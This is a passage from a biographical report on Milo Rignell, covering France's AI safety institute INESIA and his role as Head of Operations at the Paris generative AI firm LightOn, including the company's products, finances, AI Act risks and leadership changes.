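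France put INESIA under the kind of government control that Rignell had advised against for the independent authority he proposed. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works under the prime minister, leads INESIA, according to the online publication Indiplomacy. ANSSI belongs to the same secretariat.

The European Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so a French authority that supervised those models directly would now largely duplicate the Commission's work. Member states appoint their own authorities for most other AI systems. In September 2025, the French government proposed dividing oversight of these systems among existing regulators, with the consumer protection directorate, the DGCCRF, as coordinator.

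INESIA's budget does not seem to be public. Inria has a separate €13.5 million programme to evaluate the safety and reliability of AI, as LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026) reported in October. Even if Inria spent all of it in one year, that would be a small fraction of the British institute's annual budget.

The 2023 paper's reasoning is still current in France. In December 2026, Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* described France as far behind the United States and China in creating models, but trying to gain influence in AI safety through the expertise of its national institute, INESIA. No available source credits Rignell with this policy or the creation of INESIA. Other countries had set up similar bodies before he proposed one for France, and he had consulted French officials who worked on AI, so he may have picked up some of these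 ideas from them.

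## The move to the AI company LightOn

Rignell left Institut Montaigne's staff to become Head of Operations at LightOn, a private company in Paris. LightOn sells generative AI (software that writes text and other content on request) to businesses and public bodies. His job is a management post that includes some policy work.

### When he started

Rignell probably moved from Institut Montaigne to LightOn between January and late July 2024, though neither employer seems to have published a start date. The institute still listed him as staff in January, and LightOn's French staff page, *Livrer une GenAI inégalée aux entreprises*, included "Milo, Head of Operation" in an archived copy from 27 July. LightOn lists most employees by first name only, but the biography is clearly Rignell's because it mentions the Oxford degree, Institut Montaigne, the two AI papers and Destination AI.

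LightOn's *Document d'enregistrement* (2024), prepared for its stock market listing, lists a leadership team made up of two co-founders and the heads of technology, finance, sales administration, product and marketing, direct sales, partnerships and customer service. The French financial markets regulator approved the document on 21 October 2024. Rignell is not among the nine, although the July page shows that he had already joined the company, so he was working outside the leadership team. Institut Montaigne's March 2025 infrastructure report called him LightOn's director of operations, and its readers would probably have assumed that he was part of that team.

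LightOn's biography names Teech, the education start-up he had co-founded, which the institute's accounts of his career leave out. It is less reliable on his think tank years. It credits him with writing "several" reports on digital policy, although those were collective studies. It also says Destination AI "trained over 300 000 people", but Institut Montaigne counts that number as learners, not all of whom finished. The figure does show that the course had reached 300,000 people by July 2024.

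### What LightOn sells

The scientists Igor Carron, Laurent Daudet, Sylvain Gigan and Florent Krzakala founded LightOn in 2016. They began by developing an optical processor, a device that uses light to do the calculations behind AI quickly and with little energy. In 2020 they turned to generative AI, and by 2024 the company had built twelve large language models.

LightOn's main product is Paradigm, a platform that lets an organisation's employees search its documents, ask questions about them and automate routine tasks. Customers can install it on their own servers. A second product, Forge, helps them build a language model or adapt an existing one.

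LightOn's main selling point is control over data, which it calls "sovereignty". A bank or a defence company may not want to send confidential files to an outside AI service, or to store them where American authorities could demand them under the CLOUD Act, a US law on access to data. LightOn itself relied partly on American companies. In October 2024 the current version of its model Alfred was based on Meta's Llama 3, and LightOn used cloud services from Amazon and Google. This weakens any claim that LightOn offers a fully French alternative, but it need not worry a customer who runs Paradigm in its own building, since the data stay there whoever built the original model.

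LightOn was not the French competitor to OpenAI and Anthropic that Rignell had wanted public money to help create. Its model Alfred had 8 billion parameters, less than a twentieth as many as the GPT model he had written about in 2021. LightOn described this size as a compromise between performance and ease of installation. The company had also trained Alfred to indicate when the material supplied with a question did not contain the answer, instead of inventing one. This is a modest example of the trustworthy AI Rignell had written about, though it has little to do with the catastrophic risks in his papers.

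### What the job involves

According to the biography, Rignell is responsible for "structuring and scaling the company's internal operations", including finance, legal matters and human resources. He also looks for new customers and handles public policy for the company.

LightOn had 26 staff at the end of 2023 and 41 by October 2024, and it planned to hire about 50 more by 2027. On 26 November 2024 it listed its shares on Euronext Growth Paris, a stock market for smaller companies, which meant publishing regular accounts and setting up board committees. LightOn had warned investors that its financial and administrative systems would have to grow with the business. It sometimes relied on simple purchase orders instead of detailed contracts with customers, which would make unpaid bills harder to recover. Five people had recently left to start their own company, taking knowledge of LightOn's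 technology with them. Rignell's duties, as his biography describes them, cover both contracts and staffing, but nothing public shows what he did about either.

The company's sales were also very uneven. They rose from €1.8 million in 2022 to €8 million in 2023, then came to only €614,000 in the first half of 2024. This may be partly because LightOn recorded the revenue from a licence on delivery, so one large contract could transform a year's results. Even so, its target of about €40 million for 2027 was very ambitious. LightOn later presented its 2024 results as a "transition to a SaaS model with recurring revenue", which means selling software by subscription.

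The extent of Rignell's authority over finance and personnel is uncertain. Alexis Zeringer had been LightOn's finance director since late 2022, and Armelle Bonny ran human resources. Both belonged to the leadership team, but Rignell did not. In April 2025, LightOn (2025) announced that it had appointed a Chief Financial and Administrative Officer, Cécile Givron, an accountant by background with over 25 years in finance. Rignell's biography stayed the same. He may coordinate the work of these specialists, or the biography may describe a broader job than the one he now does.

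The policy work is easier to understand because LightOn depends on governments. Public bodies buy its software, regulate its products and subsidise its research. By the end of 2023, LightOn had received €204,000 in grants and repayable advances for developing its AI. It received another grant of €373,000 in the first half of 2024, equal to about 60% of its sales in those six months. It had also won access to supercomputers through competitive tenders. LightOn told investors that a change in public support, or more generous support for a French or European competitor, could affect its growth.

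Rignell was well qualified for this side of the job. He had spent years writing for policymakers and had consulted Carron for his 2024 paper. LightOn also had links with government through Daudet, whom the French presidency and the OECD regularly consulted on how to support the AI industry.

### The AI Act as a business risk

In the same registration document, LightOn listed the AI Act, which Rignell had written about, among its major risks. Its models count as general-purpose AI, so it expected to have to prepare technical documentation, respect European copyright law and provide information about its training data. Alfred was far too small to fall under the stricter rules for models with "systemic" risks.

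A company can face heavy obligations even for a small model, depending on how customers use it. If a bank used Paradigm to help decide who gets a loan, the system could fall under the AI Act's high-risk rules. A company that sells one platform to many industries cannot easily predict every use. Rignell's 2023 proposal to extend the high-risk obligations to general-purpose systems would have given a company like LightOn more certainty, but also much more work.

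LightOn's main concerns about complying were that it might face unexpected expenses, need more compliance staff, and have to give up some countries or industries. These are serious risks for a company of 41 people. A large American competitor can spread the cost of a legal team over billions in sales, while LightOn would have to pay for similar expertise out of a few million. Common rules may protect careful companies from careless rivals, as Rignell had argued, but may also favour big companies over small ones.

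LightOn cited penalties of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, depending on the offence and the size of the company, but the risk was smaller than those figures suggest. The AI Act reserves that maximum for banned practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, which are very different from searching a company's documents. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is also the lower of the two amounts. On LightOn's 2023 sales, 7% would have been about €560,000, which would still hurt the company.

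LightOn also warned that American customers might insist on a contract clause requiring compliance with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which made developers of certain powerful models share safety test results with the US government. The company said it might be unable to guarantee compliance, which would slow its growth. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. LightOn also expected more lawsuits if the European Union made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation, and feared that some countries might restrict open models, such as the one underlying Alfred.

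None of this proves that LightOn opposed the AI Act, because companies that sell shares to the public have to warn investors about risks, and their lawyers have good reason to include every plausible one. European concern about data may even help LightOn, since its customers pay for control and confidentiality.

LightOn tried to influence how the law would work in practice. It said it was "very involved" in French and European discussions about AI policy. It was also in contact with French and European organisations as the European Commission set up its AI Office, and wanted the detailed rules to take account of European AI companies' interests. Rignell's duties include public policy, so he may have taken part, but no public source connects him with a particular meeting or position. The warnings to investors came from the company and don't show that his own views changed.

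Rignell is still a fellow of Institut Montaigne while he works for LightOn, which has a direct interest in AI subsidies and regulation. The institute discloses his LightOn job in the first sentence of his profile, as archived in March 2026. That job is relevant to anything new he writes for the institute on AI policy.

### Changes at the top

Both founders who ran LightOn when Rignell joined have since given up their executive posts. Daudet left his operational role on 1 September 2025 to return to academia. According to LightOn (2025), he would stay on the board, remain a significant shareholder and chair a new Strategic Council to advise on the company's long-term direction.

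Carron resigned as chairman, chief executive and director on 9 July 2026. LightOn (2026) announced the same day that the board had divided his two main jobs. Jean-Philippe Baert, who had more than 30 years' experience in business software, including at Salesforce, became chief executive. Marie de Lauzon, an independent director since the 2024 stock market listing, became chair.

The announcement gave no reason for Carron's resignation. De Lauzon said the board's priority was to strengthen sales and turn the company's technology into recurring revenue. By October 2026, LightOn's *Investors* was advertising a new plan to "accelerate sales and change scale". The company had also renewed its bond financing, for up to €4 million, to make its cash last longer. If Rignell is still there, finding customers has probably become a more urgent part of his job.

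Rignell still appears to be LightOn's Head of Operations. LightOn's *Our Team* listed him in that role on 21 September 2026, more than two months after Carron resigned. However, the page was partly out of date. It listed no one under executive management, although Baert had been chief executive since July, and it still listed as an intern someone who was already an intern in July 2024. The text about Rignell was also more than two years old. LightOn has been slow to correct its website before. In November 2025, LightOn's *Deliver Amazing GenAI to Enterprise* still called Daudet co-chief executive, two months after he had stopped doing that job.

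On the other hand, LightOn had revised the team page since 2024, adding Givron and removing several people, including the product and marketing director, but it kept Rignell. His absence from the investor page means little, because LightOn names only its most senior executives there. It listed Carron and Daudet in July 2025 and now lists only Baert.

LightOn did not mention Rignell when it announced its leadership changes, and there is no public sign that he has left for another employer. He most likely still runs operations there, under a chief executive who joined two years after him.
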